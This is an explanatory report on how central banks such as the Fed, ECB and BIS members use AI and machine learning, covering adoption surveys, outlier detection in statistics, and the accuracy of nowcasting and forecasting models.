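# AI inside central banks: objectives, human oversight and accountability

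## What do central banks do, and which kinds of AI are involved?

A central bank is the public institution that issues a currency and sets the interest rate that most other borrowing costs follow. Many central banks also supervise commercial banks, though in some countries a separate agency does this. Both central banks and these agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it is machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Newer tools include language models, which read and produce text. These institutions use AI to estimate the current state of the economy, look for trouble at banks and in payment systems, and prepare analysis for the officials who make the decisions.

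### The main functions

The best-known function of central banks is monetary policy, which means moving a short-term interest rate to steer inflation and, in some countries, employment. In the United States, this is the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other. When it rises, mortgages and company loans tend to become more expensive, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. These effects take time, so the people who set the rate have to act on a forecast. They often have to estimate current conditions too, because official figures for output and prices come out weeks after the period they describe.

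In supervision, examiners check whether individual banks could absorb losses and meet withdrawals, and they can require changes at banks that could not. To guard financial stability, central banks watch the financial system as a whole. In July 2026, Federal Reserve staff judged that borrowing by hedge funds was near its all-time high and concentrated in the largest funds, according to the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee July 28–29, 2026* (2026). Central banks also oversee the systems that carry payments between banks, and some run these systems themselves. They also collect, clean and publish statistics, partly for their own use and partly as a public service. Most central banks were applying AI and other big-data methods across these areas before language models became popular, according to the BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025).

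### The Fed, the ECB and the BIS

Three institutions account for most of the documents on this subject, and their powers differ.

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. Congress created it in 1913 and amended its founding law in 1977 to set two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, now known as the dual mandate. According to *The Fed Explained* (Federal Reserve, 2021), the Fed has a Board of seven governors in Washington, twelve regional Reserve Banks, and a committee that sets interest rates, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). The FOMC has twelve voting members: the seven governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other eleven Reserve Bank presidents, who vote in rotation. The Fed also supervises banks and runs payment services.

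The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Its Governing Council consists of six executive board members and the governors of those countries' central banks. The European Union's treaties make price stability the ECB's primary objective, whereas the Fed's two goals have equal standing. Since 2014 the ECB has also directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, while national authorities supervise most of the smaller ones.

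The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, is a forum and a bank for central banks, which own it. It takes their deposits, hosts their committees, publishes research and builds experimental software, but it does not regulate them. A task force from central banks in the Americas wrote *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), a typical BIS publication that proposes ten non-binding actions central banks "may want to undertake".

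Independence means that the law sets a central bank's goals and the central bank chooses how to pursue them without asking the government's permission. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, and the Fed funds itself mainly from interest on the securities it owns. These protections have come under pressure. Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, notes that President Donald Trump has tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook.

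That freedom comes with accountability, which means that unelected officials must explain what they did and answer for it. The Fed answers to Congress, and it publishes a statement after each regular policy meeting, minutes three weeks later and a full transcript after about five years.

### From data to an interest rate decision

A meeting such as the FOMC's on 15 and 16 September 2026 draws on two kinds of information, figures and interviews. The figures include price indexes, payrolls and the reports that banks file. Some contain errors, and a model can search for entries that look wrong. BIS describes a two-step routine in which software flags suspicious values and experts check them, with their corrections improving the next search. Staff at the Reserve Banks also interview business owners, bankers and other local contacts, and publish a summary called the Beige Book about two weeks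 before each meeting. A language model can sort and summarise such text, or score it for optimism, producing a number that other models can use.

Staff then work out where the economy stands. By mid-September 2026, the consumer and producer price indexes for August were available, but the personal consumption expenditures index, which the Fed uses for its 2 per cent inflation goal, was not. Staff used the first two to estimate a twelve-month increase of 3.8 per cent in the third, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee September 15–16, 2026* (2026). An estimate of the present or most recent quarter (here, a month) made before the official figure is published is called a nowcast. Nowcasting is the most obvious use for machine learning, which can combine hundreds of indicators where an economist might follow a dozen. However, a change in how an index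 is compiled can make such a model inaccurate. The agency that compiles the expenditures index was about to change its method, and the same minutes give a staff estimate for August of 3.6 per cent under the new one. A model trained on the old series would have been off by 0.2 points even if it had estimated that series correctly.

After the nowcast, staff prepare a forecast. The Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials* explains that the Board's staff put their analysis and projections in a document called Tealbook A and the committee's policy options in Tealbook B. A machine learning forecast can be used to check the projections in Tealbook A, and a model can simulate how inflation and employment might develop under each option in Tealbook B.

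Each Reserve Bank president is also briefed by the bank's own staff. Spencer Krane, who had guided the process in Chicago for 23 years, described it to the Chicago Fed (2024). Eleven days before a meeting, his colleagues start their own forecast, partly to have a view independent of the Board's. Staff write memos on special topics, such as a car workers' strike or an oddity in the housing market. On the Wednesday of the following week, 40 or 50 people debate all of this with the president for three hours or more. A much smaller group, cleared to see the Board's confidential papers, then drafts what the president will say, and the president rewrites it, sometimes during the meeting. A language model could help at several of these steps by finding earlier research, drafting a memo or looking for holes in an argument. The confidentiality rules limit which model staff could use and on whose computers.

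At the meeting the committee hears a briefing on financial markets, then the staff's review of the economy and their outlook. Participants give their views of the economy and then of policy, and the members vote. *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates* (Mueller, 2026) reports that in September all the members voted to raise the rate by a quarter of a point, the first increase in three years. In July the committee had voted nine to three to leave the rate unchanged, according to Kontan's *Federal Reserve Issues FOMC Statement* (2026). In October it voted ten to two to leave the rate unchanged, and Gioino reports that both dissenters, Cook and the Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack, wanted another increase.

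Everyone at those meetings had the same staff forecast. Members may have doubted it to different degrees, or they may have agreed on the outlook but disagreed about how much inflation to risk for the sake of jobs. A better nowcast could reduce the first kind of disagreement but would do little for the second. Krane said of the whole exercise, "There's no kind of automatic rule that you can write down".

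Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, opened a review in June that could change how the Fed makes and communicates decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review* (2026). It has already led to one change, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). The Fed will still meet eight times a year, but one meeting in 2027 will deal only with strategy and is not expected to include a vote on the rate. Warsh expects two such meetings in 2028.

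### From data to a decision about a bank

A supervisory decision follows similar steps but applies to one specific firm. Suppose a bank has lent a company 1 million and set aside 20,000, called a provision, in case the loan isn't fully repaid. The bank reports the loan to its supervisor, along with thousands of others. A model compares the company with similar borrowers at every bank in the country and estimates the likely loss at 150,000. An examiner asks the bank to explain its provision and perhaps finds good collateral that the model had no data on. If the bank's reasons are inadequate, the supervisor can require a larger provision. The Central Bank of Brazil has a tool for the comparison step, called ADAM, which BIS describes as finding borrowers whose expected losses their lenders understate.

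Models can also be used earlier, to search inspection reports and news for signs of trouble, and later, to draft the letter to the bank. The authority to act stays with an institution. In the United States, the Reserve Banks supervise under powers that the Federal Reserve Board delegates to them. In the euro area, a supervisory board drafts decisions and the ECB's Governing Council adopts them. The supervised bank can ask for reasons and contest them, so being able to explain a model's output matters more in supervision than in forecasting.

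### How a model learns, and the main types

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Training means feeding it past cases with known outcomes and adjusting the parameters until its answers come close to what happened. "Close" needs a definition, and a loss function supplies one: a formula that scores how bad an error is, where lower is better. A common choice is the average squared error,

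L = (1/n) × Σ (actual − predicted)²

where n is the number of cases and Σ means adding up over all of them. If a model predicts growth of 2.0 and 3.0 per cent for two quarters and the true figures are 2.5 and 2.0, the errors are 0.5 and −1.0, their squares 0.25 and 1.0, and the loss 0.625. The larger miss accounts for most of the score.

A low loss on the training data is weak evidence that a model will forecast well, because a model with enough parameters can overfit, memorising every past quarter, including chance fluctuations. To guard against this, modellers hold back some data during training and compute the loss on it afterwards, which economists call testing out of sample. With economic data, the held-back portion should come later than the training data, because a forecaster can't train on the future.

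A decision tree is the easiest type to picture. It sorts cases by a series of questions. Has the borrower missed a payment? If so, have its sales fallen? If so, is it in construction? Each path ends in a group of similar cases, and the tree's prediction is the average outcome in that group. The questions are set during training. Anyone can read a small tree, but it can change a lot when a few cases in the data change.

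A random forest trains many decision trees on different subsets of the data and combines their answers, so the errors of individual trees tend to cancel out. This usually improves accuracy but makes the result harder to follow, because it can depend on several hundred trees. A variant, the isolation forest, finds outliers by splitting the data at random and flagging entries that end up alone after only a few splits. Supervisors and statisticians often use both.

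A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights (the network's parameters), adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. These networks can handle text and images once they are converted into lists of numbers. They can also pick up relationships that a straight-line formula would miss, such as a rise in oil prices that matters only when inflation is already high. However, they are less explainable, meaning that it is harder for people to state why a model gave a particular output. BIS describes a tension between accuracy and explainability, which matters more to central banks than to most users because central banks have to give the public reasons for their decisions.

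A language model is a very large neural network trained to predict the next word in a text. Most current ones use the transformer, a 2017 design that weighs each word against the others around it, and so treats "interest" differently in "interest rate" and "interest in the proposal". Further training adapts a model to a task or subject. When BIS researchers retrained two small open models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), on central bank speeches and papers, accuracy on monetary terminology rose from 50–60 per cent to about 90 per cent. This supports specialised training, but because the models are old, it is weak evidence of how a current model would do without it. Because language models produce plausible text, they can also state falsehoods fluently, an error known as hallucination.

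### Predicting, recommending and deciding

The BIS governance report adopts a definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which a system's outputs can be "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". These are very different tasks for a public authority to delegate to AI.

"Inflation was 3.8 per cent in August" is a prediction until the official figure comes out, and then anyone can check it. "Raise the rate by a quarter of a point" is a recommendation. It relies on predictions about what would happen with and without the increase, but also on a ranking of those outcomes, which requires judging how much unemployment is worth accepting for a given reduction in inflation. No later statistic can show whether that ranking was right. A decision is the act itself, such as a vote to change the rate or an order requiring a bank to set more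 money aside, and it has legal effect whether or not the reasoning behind it was sound.

In practice, these categories overlap because predictions and content can shape decisions. A model that ranks 10,000 loans by risk only makes predictions, but if examiners have time to open only 200 files, its ranking determines which loans they review and which banks they visit. Software that holds every payment scoring above a fixed threshold also turns a prediction into a decision. A summary that leaves out an awkward finding can narrow the reader's choices without the reader knowing.

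In some experiments, AI makes the decisions itself. BIS cites tests by Aldasoro and Desai of AI agents, which are language models set up to take a series of actions towards a goal. The agents managed a bank's cash in a payment system, choosing whether to pay at once or hold money back, much as human cash managers do. BIS expects central banks to use language models mainly as staff assistants in the near term, and to prepare for agents that take over narrowly defined tasks after that.

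## How many central banks use AI, and for which tasks?

Most central banks now use AI somewhere, but far fewer rely on it for regular work. Estimates of use published since 2025 range from 11 to 89 per cent. Use has grown in that time, but much of the variation is because the surveys used different questions and went to different departments.

### The Irving Fisher Committee's surveys

*AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026), the newest report on the subject, links the growing interest in AI to the wide range of central bank activities it could support. The report came out on 28 October 2026. Cova wrote it for the Irving Fisher Committee, a forum of central bank statisticians and economists that the BIS hosts. The committee had 110 members when it published its latest annual report (Irving Fisher Committee, 2026).

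Between September and November 2024, the committee collected answers from 60 jurisdictions, nearly half of them in Europe. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that 88 per cent said they were using generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, code or images. The question was whether the institution was "currently using" it, so an institution could answer yes even if only one team used a chatbot.

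Answers to a separate question about the stage of adoption show more modest use. A quarter of respondents had several AI applications in production, meaning regular use rather than trials. Another 33 per cent had a limited number in production, 30 per cent had only a few pilot projects, and 12 per cent had nothing. Araujo and colleagues describe adoption as "mostly limited to pilot projects", which slightly understates their own figures, since 58 per cent of respondents had something in production. They also write that about a quarter of use cases reach full-scale production, but the committee asked about institutions, not projects. A central bank with five tools in daily use and twenty abandoned pilots would count as being in production, even though only 20 per cent of its projects had succeeded.

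Forty-five per cent of respondents called AI a high priority for their strategic goals over the next two years, 42 per cent a normal priority and 13 per cent a low one. AI projects generally took less than 5 per cent of an institution's total budget, but almost half of those who answered the budget question expected the share to be at least 5 per cent three years later, and a few expected more than 10 per cent. Even 5 per cent is a lot for a technology still mostly on trial. The budget question was optional and concerned intentions, so the answers are more reliable as a measure of enthusiasm than as a forecast of spending.

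About half of the respondents from emerging economies expected to reach the 5 per cent mark, compared with less than a quarter of those from advanced economies. Asian central banks were especially likely to call AI a high priority. The SEACEN Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) describes similar interest among central banks in the Asia-Pacific region, which are trying to benefit from AI while protecting the financial system and their own data.

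### Why reserve managers gave a different answer

A few months after the committee published its figure of 88 per cent, OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) reported that, by contrast, 61 per cent of central banks said AI was not yet supporting their operations in any meaningful way. OMFIF, the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, is a think tank that works with central banks and public investors. Its figure comes from an annual survey about reserve management, the investment of a central bank's foreign currency and gold.

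The two results are compatible because, at the same central bank, the press office may translate speeches with a language model while the people who invest the reserves have no AI tool. Reserve managers were also asked about meaningful support, and one who occasionally asks a chatbot to summarise the news could fairly say that this doesn't qualify. OMFIF spoke with ten central banks and found that most were trying AI only on low-risk work, such as scanning market news, flagging anomalies and summarising reports. The banks furthest ahead with AI were also the most worried about its risks.

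The reported share is lower still for reserve management alone. In *Trends in reserve management* (2025), a survey by the trade publication Central Banking, ten central banks, or 11.4 per cent, said they were actively using AI or machine learning to optimise their reserve management.

AI use had risen by 2026, though it is hard to say by how much. OMFIF's *Global Public Investor 2026* (2026) reports that 89 per cent of central banks in developed economies and 44 per cent in emerging markets have "some form" of AI implementation. Both figures are above the 39 per cent left after subtracting the 61 per cent from the 2025 total. But "some form" is an easier test than "meaningful", so part of the increase may come from the wording. Reserve managers expect AI to change their work moderately in the next 12 months, giving an average rating of three on a scale from one to five, according to Central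 Banking's *Managers predict moderate AI impact on reserves* (2026).

Emerging-market central banks told the Irving Fisher Committee that they planned to spend a larger share of their budgets on AI than other central banks did, yet their reserve managers are half as likely to use AI. They may be catching up from a lower base, or their plans may have been optimistic.

### What supervisors and economists reported in 2026

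Supervisors report the fastest growth in AI use. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) shows that 74.3 per cent of 35 responding institutions used AI in supervision, up from 24.2 per cent a year before. With so few respondents, a change in who replied could account for some of the rise. Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* (2026) lists summarisation and document preparation as the most common uses. An authority can start on those by buying licences for an existing language model, which makes rapid growth more plausible.

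Economists adopted AI more gradually. In a survey of 31 central banks, most economics departments said they had added machine learning or other AI to their traditional models, which remain their first choice for forecasting. Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* (2026) also reports that about four-fifths of the larger institutions, those with more than 795 staff, make some use of AI. Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026) puts the average impact of AI on economists' work at three out of five, nearly 50 per cent higher than in 2023 and 2024. This score measures how affected people feel, and an economist could give a high one because AI affects the economy they study. Some departments did, though, report a "major impact" for the first time since the question was introduced in 2023, according to Central Banking's *AI impact and usage growing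 in central bank economics departments* (2026).

Risk departments, which manage risks to the central bank itself, lag behind supervisors in using AI. According to Central Banking's *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management* (2026), 39.6 per cent of 48 respondents do not use AI.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers regulators as well as central banks. Two in ten of these authorities reported "advanced AI adoption", and financial firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). That share is close to the quarter of central banks that had several applications in production in 2024. The two measures differ, but both suggest that heavy users are a small part of a much larger group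 that has at least tried AI.

| Source | Who answered | Date | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Araujo and colleagues | 60 jurisdictions | Late 2024 | Any generative AI in the institution | 88% |
| Araujo and colleagues | The same | Late 2024 | Several applications in production | 25% |
| OMFIF | Central banks, on reserve management | 2025 | No meaningful support from AI | 61% |
| Central Banking | Central banks, on reserve management | 2025 | Active use to optimise operations | 11.4% |
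| OMFIF | Central banks in developed economies | 2026 | Some form of implementation | 89% |
| OMFIF | Central banks in emerging markets | 2026 | Some form of implementation | 44% |
| Central Banking | 35 supervisory institutions | 2026 | Any AI use in supervision | 74.3% |
| Central Banking | 48 risk departments | 2026 | Any AI use | 60.4% |
| Reuters, on the Cambridge survey | Central banks and regulators | 2026 | "Advanced" adoption | About 20% |

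### Which tasks are furthest along

The Irving Fisher Committee asked each institution which areas it used AI in, but asked for only one overall stage of adoption, so any ranking of tasks by how far they have progressed toward production is approximate.

Central banks probably use AI most for everyday work with text and code. In 2024, those with generative AI used it mainly to write text and code, and searching for or generating information accounted for 30 per cent of all the AI projects they described. The 2026 answers from supervisors and risk departments fit this pattern. Risk staff mostly use AI for research, drafting and transcription. Such tools need little development, and staff can usually tell at once whether a summary is useful, though not always whether it is correct.

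Economic analysis is almost as common. Modelling and sentiment analysis, which turns the tone of a text into a number, made up 32 per cent of the projects in 2024, the largest share of any group. Many of these were research projects, however, and a model can appear in several working papers without being used in a forecast. The 2026 survey of economics departments suggests that machine learning has since become a normal supplement to older methods, though its use alone doesn't show how much it improves forecasts.

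Work on data, including checking for errors, made up 22 per cent. Statistics departments used AI mainly to process and analyse figures they had already collected. Some also used it to create synthetic data, which are artificial records that researchers can study without seeing confidential information.

Analysis for supervision ranks lower but is catching up. Respondents in 2024 described few concrete projects, but by 2026, 45.7 per cent of supervisory institutions were using AI for data analysis. Payments and cyber security also had few projects in 2024. Investing reserves probably comes last. OMFIF reports that central banks do not use AI for reserve investment decisions that carry financial, reputational or political consequences.

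### Where expectations run ahead of use

The central banks surveyed expected AI to have the largest effects in cyber security, research and statistics. They had many projects in research and statistics, sometimes more than their expectations would suggest, but few in cyber security. They also had high expectations for AI in payments and the supervision of individual banks, but little in operation. They expected a milder effect on monetary policy.

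The gaps are less precise than they look in the committee's chart, which compares two scores from 1 to 5. For expected impact, the score is an average of the answers, in which "highly impactful" counts as 5, "not impactful at all" as 2 and "not sure" as 1. An honest "not sure" thus drags an area down further than a flat no. For current use, the area with the most reports gets 5, the area with the fewest gets 1, and the others fall in between:

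score = 1 + 4 × (reports − fewest) / (most − fewest)

If 40 central banks used AI in statistics and 10 in payments, the two areas would score 5 and 1. They would still score 5 and 1 if the counts were 40 and 39. The order of the areas is informative, but the distance between an expectation score and a use score has no clear meaning. The results may also depend on who answered, because the committee is a network of statisticians, who are likely to know about every project in their own department but fewer of those in the security team.

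Still, there are good reasons to expect delays in cyber defence and payments. Both involve confidential data, and three-quarters of respondents restrict the use of such data in AI tools, for example by allowing it only on separate computers without internet access. Respondents most often named shortages of skilled staff and the need to deal with risks as barriers. Individual business areas developed 68 per cent of projects on their own. That works for a pilot, but putting a tool into production also requires the IT and security departments and whoever controls the budget. Araujo and colleagues add that the computing systems at many central banks can support only a few pilots at a time.

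### How a model finds errors in official statistics

Outlier detection, the search for entries that don't fit the rest, is more common at central banks than most other uses of AI. Central banks need it because preserving the quality and credibility of their data is a main concern for those that use AI, according to BIS. Naudon (2025), in *IFC survey on central banks' use of AI and ML*, named data quality as a priority because good AI depends on good data and AI can help to get the data right.

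A statistics department might receive 10,000 loan records a month. Most are either credit card loans, at 9 to 20 per cent and due within two years, or mortgages, at 3 to 5 per cent over 20 to 30 years. If one record showed a loan at 15 per cent over 25 years, the combination would look wrong. A traditional check, which rejects values outside a permitted range, would still accept it, because 15 per cent is normal for a card and 25 years is normal for a mortgage.

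An isolation forest can catch it. The software takes a random sample of, say, 256 records, picks a column at random and cuts the records in two at a random value. It then cuts each part again, and continues until every record is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. A cut at 8 per cent would put the odd loan among the card loans, and a cut at ten years would then leave it by itself. An ordinary mortgage has dozens of near neighbours and takes many more cuts to separate. Since a single tree might isolate a record by luck, the software builds a hundred or more and averages the number of cuts. It turns the average, h, into a score,

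s = 2^(−h/c)

where c is the number of cuts that a record in a sample of that size would need on average, about 10.2 for 256 records. If the odd loan needs 4 cuts on average, it scores 0.76. An ordinary mortgage that needs 12 scores 0.44. Scores well above 0.5 suggest an outlier, but the formula cannot show whether the record is a mistake.

Experts do that, and their time limits how many records they can check. If they can examine 100 a month, they take the 100 with the highest scores. They compare each record with the previous month's and ask the bank if they still can't tell whether it is wrong. Perhaps 30 turn out to be errors, such as a mistyped rate, and 70 are correct. The 15 per cent loan might be old card debt that the bank has agreed to let a customer repay slowly.

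In the feedback step of the BIS routine, staff use the experts' answers to improve how records are flagged. An isolation forest can't learn from these answers by itself because it measures only how unusual a record is, so staff have to adjust the process in other ways. They can add a column that marks renegotiated loans, so that these no longer look unusual, or change the score at which a record goes to an expert. Once they have enough checked cases, they can train a second model, such as a random forest, to estimate which flagged records are likely to be real errors. If 60 of the next 100 records the experts check are wrong instead of 30, the same experts correct twice as many errors.

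However, experts see only the records the model flags, so their feedback gives no information about the errors the model missed. To estimate those, they also need to check some unflagged records. Suppose they draw 200 at random from the other 9,900 and find one error. The best estimate is then about 50 missed errors, more than the 30 the model caught. But this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single error. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from one or two to about 270, so a careful department would check a larger sample or combine results over several months.

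The more serious danger is that software could change a figure that is correct. When a bank loses a fifth of its deposits in a week, the figure it reports looks much like a typing error. If software replaced it with a more ordinary value, the statistics would look cleaner, but supervisors would lose an early sign of a bank run.

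## How well does machine learning forecast the economy?

Machine learning models can forecast unemployment and output growth a few months ahead noticeably better than simple statistical rules. For inflation, the gain is small on average, and a very simple rule often forecasts the next month better. Many published tests also overstate the models' accuracy because they use data that forecasters did not have at the time.

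### Why central banks have to estimate the present

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, is the main measure of economic growth. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes its first figure, the advance estimate, about a month after a quarter ends, and two more estimates over the next two months. When the New York Fed launched its nowcast in April 2016, the first figure for the current quarter was more than three months away. The previous quarter's figure had not been published yet either, as *Just Released* (2016), a post on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, pointed out.

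The wait for an official estimate can be longer. By late November 2025 the bureau had cancelled its advance estimate for the third quarter and had not scheduled the next one. Calculated Risk (2025), an economics blog, listed other estimates of growth, with Bank of America at 2.8 per cent, Goldman Sachs at 3.8 and the Atlanta Fed's model at 3.9. These rates are annualised, which means they show how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. Almost two months after the quarter had ended, informed estimates still differed by 1.1 percentage points.

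Official figures are also uncertain, because statisticians revise them as fuller records come in. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) cites research by Dean Croushore that found an average revision to US GDP growth of more than one percentage point at an annualised rate.

### How the New York Fed builds its nowcast

The New York Fed's model draws on 35 monthly and quarterly series, including payrolls, retail sales, building permits and surveys of manufacturers. These are released on different dates. A survey for March may come out in the middle of March, the payroll count in early April and the trade figures in May. On any given day, some series are therefore a month or two behind others. An ordinary regression needs a value for every series, so it would have to ignore the newest figures.

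Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, describe how a dynamic factor model gets around this. It assumes that a few common forces, or factors, move all the series together, although nobody can observe the factors directly:

y_t = μ + ι g_t + Λ f_t + e_t

Here y_t is the list of series in month t, and μ holds their averages. The term g_t is a slow-moving trend in long-run growth, and ι lets it affect only the output series. The factors are in f_t, and the loadings Λ set how strongly each series responds to each factor. Whatever is left over, such as the effect of a strike at one carmaker, goes into e_t. Both the factors and the leftovers carry over from month to month:

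f_t = Φ₁ f_{t−1} + Φ₂ f_{t−2} + Φ₃ f_{t−3} + Φ₄ f_{t−4} + new shocks

e_t = φ e_{t−1} + new shocks

One global factor affects every series. Three separate factors cover surveys, the labour market, and prices and other amounts in current dollars. A fifth factor operates only from March to September 2020, to absorb the effects of the pandemic.

If the payroll count is unexpectedly strong, the estimates of the global and labour factors go up. Through the loadings, so do the estimates for series that haven't come out yet, including GDP. Since GDP is quarterly, the model has to convert monthly growth into quarterly growth. For the first quarter of a year the conversion is roughly

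quarterly growth ≈ ⅓ November + ⅔ December + January + ⅔ February + ⅓ March

January counts three times as much as March because a rise in January lifts output in all three months of the quarter, while a rise in March lifts it in only one.

Staff update the nowcast every Friday. What moves it is "news", the difference between a published figure and the model's prediction of that figure:

change in nowcast = Σ weight × (published − predicted)

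Suppose the nowcast is 2.0 per cent. The model predicted that retail sales would rise by 0.5 per cent, but they fell by 0.1 per cent. With a weight of 0.4, this news of −0.6 lowers the nowcast by 0.24. Industrial production then rises by 0.4 per cent instead of the predicted 0.2, which adds 0.10 with a weight of 0.5. The new nowcast is 1.86 per cent. If the model had correctly predicted the fall in sales, the sales figure would not have changed the nowcast. On 20 January 2023, weak retail sales and industrial production lowered the actual nowcast for that quarter in this way. The final nowcast was 1.9 per cent. The bureau's advance estimate was 1.1 per cent, later revised to 2.0, so the nowcast was closer to the revised figure than the advance estimate was.

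Economists chose this model's structure by hand, so it isn't machine learning in the sense that a random forest is. But it is one of the benchmarks machine learning has to beat.

### What the pandemic did to the nowcast

The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which is expressed here in percentage points. Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed the nowcasts their current model would have made each week since 2006, using only the data available at the time. Up to the end of 2019, the last nowcast before each release had an RMSE of about 1.1 points against the advance estimate, compared with about 1.5 for nowcasts made two months earlier. From late 2020 to early 2023, the RMSE of the last nowcast was about 2.8. New data also became less useful, since the nowcast made four weeks before the release was slightly more accurate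 than the one made the day before it. That period has only ten quarters, and about two-fifths of the total squared error comes from the first quarter of 2022, for which the nowcast was 4.1 per cent and the advance estimate was −1.4.

In the reconstruction, the nowcast for the second quarter of 2020 was −2.2 per cent on 3 April and −16.4 two weeks later. After the April payroll figures it fell to −143.1 per cent, which is impossible because output can't fall by more than 100 per cent. The last nowcast, −36.4, was reasonably close to the advance estimate of −32.9. The model's estimates of uncertainty were much worse. After staff re-estimated the model in April, the range that should have contained the outcome with 68 per cent probability was only 6.5 points wide, and shortly afterwards the central estimate moved by more than 100 points.

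Even this record benefits from hindsight. Nobody in March 2020 could have known to add a pandemic factor that would switch off in September, and Almuzara and colleagues acknowledge that they used techniques developed later. The bank suspended the original version in September 2021 because the swings in the data had made it hard to estimate. The 2023 version allows the typical size of shocks to change over time and can mark an extreme month as an outlier, which reduces that month's effect on the estimated relationships. It was still running in August 2026, according to the New York Fed's *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center (AMEC)*.

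### Making the parts add up

GDP is by definition the sum of consumption, investment, government spending, exports and the change in inventories, minus imports. The factor equations do not enforce this relationship. Imports tend to rise when the economy is doing well, so a surprise jump in imports can raise the model's growth forecast, even though imports are subtracted when calculating GDP.

O'Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, forecast each component of GDP with a factor model, then add up the forecasts, weighted by each component's share of GDP. They tested this on the United States from the second quarter of 2006 to the end of 2024, using the data available each week. The root mean squared error was on average about 15 per cent lower than that of the New York Fed's current model. The test leaves out three extreme quarters, one in 2009 and two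 in 2020. O'Keeffe and Petrova also tried dozens of other versions over the same years, and choosing a version after seeing its scores tends to overstate how well it will do in future.

Two good models can produce very different forecasts. On 18 April 2025, the current model put first-quarter growth at 2.58 per cent and the component model put it at −3.16 per cent. Companies had apparently been importing goods ahead of new tariffs, and the component model subtracted those imports without yet including the matching rise in inventories. O'Keeffe and Petrova calculated that their nowcast would have been −0.79 per cent without the import surprises. The bureau's advance estimate, published twelve days later, was −0.3 per cent. Both models had missed by almost 2.9 percentage points, in opposite directions, while the adjusted nowcast missed by about half a point. The need for such adjustments is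 one reason staff rarely pass on a model's output unchanged.

The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* model follows the bureau's accounting even more closely. The bank says the model's estimate is purely mathematical, with no subjective adjustments. On 3 September 2026, it put third-quarter growth at 4.7 per cent. Over 51 quarters, O'Keeffe and Petrova's model was more accurate until about six weeks before the advance estimate, and GDPNow was more accurate after that. This makes sense, because close to the release most of the components are already public and the task is mainly arithmetic.

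### A real-time test in numbers

Forecasting models should be judged on what they could have predicted at the time, so a real-time test uses only the data available on each past date, before later revisions. The invented example below shows how much the choice between revised and original data can matter. Model A uses dozens of monthly indicators, and Model B relies mostly on recent GDP growth. Both forecast growth in four quarters, first with today's revised indicators and then with the indicators as first published.

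| Quarter | Actual growth | A, revised data | B, revised data | A, first-published data | B, first-published data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| RMSE | | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

With revised data, A's errors are 0.2, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.2. Their squares add up to 0.26 and average 0.065, so A's RMSE is 0.25, less than half of B's 0.55. With first-published data, A's errors are 0.9, −0.9, 0.8 and −0.8, and its RMSE rises to 0.85. B's rises only to 0.63, so B is now more accurate. A had an unfair advantage in the first test because statisticians often revise the indicators and GDP using the same late-arriving records, so the revised indicators contain information about GDP that a forecaster would not have had at the time.

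A model's measured accuracy also depends on which GDP estimate it is tested against. Before the pandemic, the New York Fed model's last nowcast had an RMSE of 1.1 against the Bureau of Economic Analysis's advance estimate but 1.4 against its third. A central bank should test against the advance estimate if it wants to anticipate the next headline figure, or a later estimate if it wants to know the true state of the economy.

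Carriero and colleagues call this problem revision bias. They distinguish it from temporal contamination, a cruder problem in which a model's training data include the period it later has to "forecast". Such look-ahead bias is especially hard to rule out with a language model, which may have been trained on newspapers from the period.

### What random forests add

The factor model is linear, so doubling a surprise doubles its effect. A random forest can represent effects that depend on combinations of variables or on thresholds, such as wage growth that affects prices only once it passes 4 per cent.

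The ECB uses a variant called a quantile regression forest, which estimates a range of outcomes. It keeps the full list of outcomes from similar past cases instead of only their average. Suppose current conditions resemble ten past quarters, after which inflation was 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.7 and 3.0 per cent. An ordinary forest would predict the average, 2.36 per cent. With the full list, staff can also see that seven of the ten outcomes are above, for example, a staff projection of 2.1 per cent, so the main risk is that inflation turns out higher than projected.

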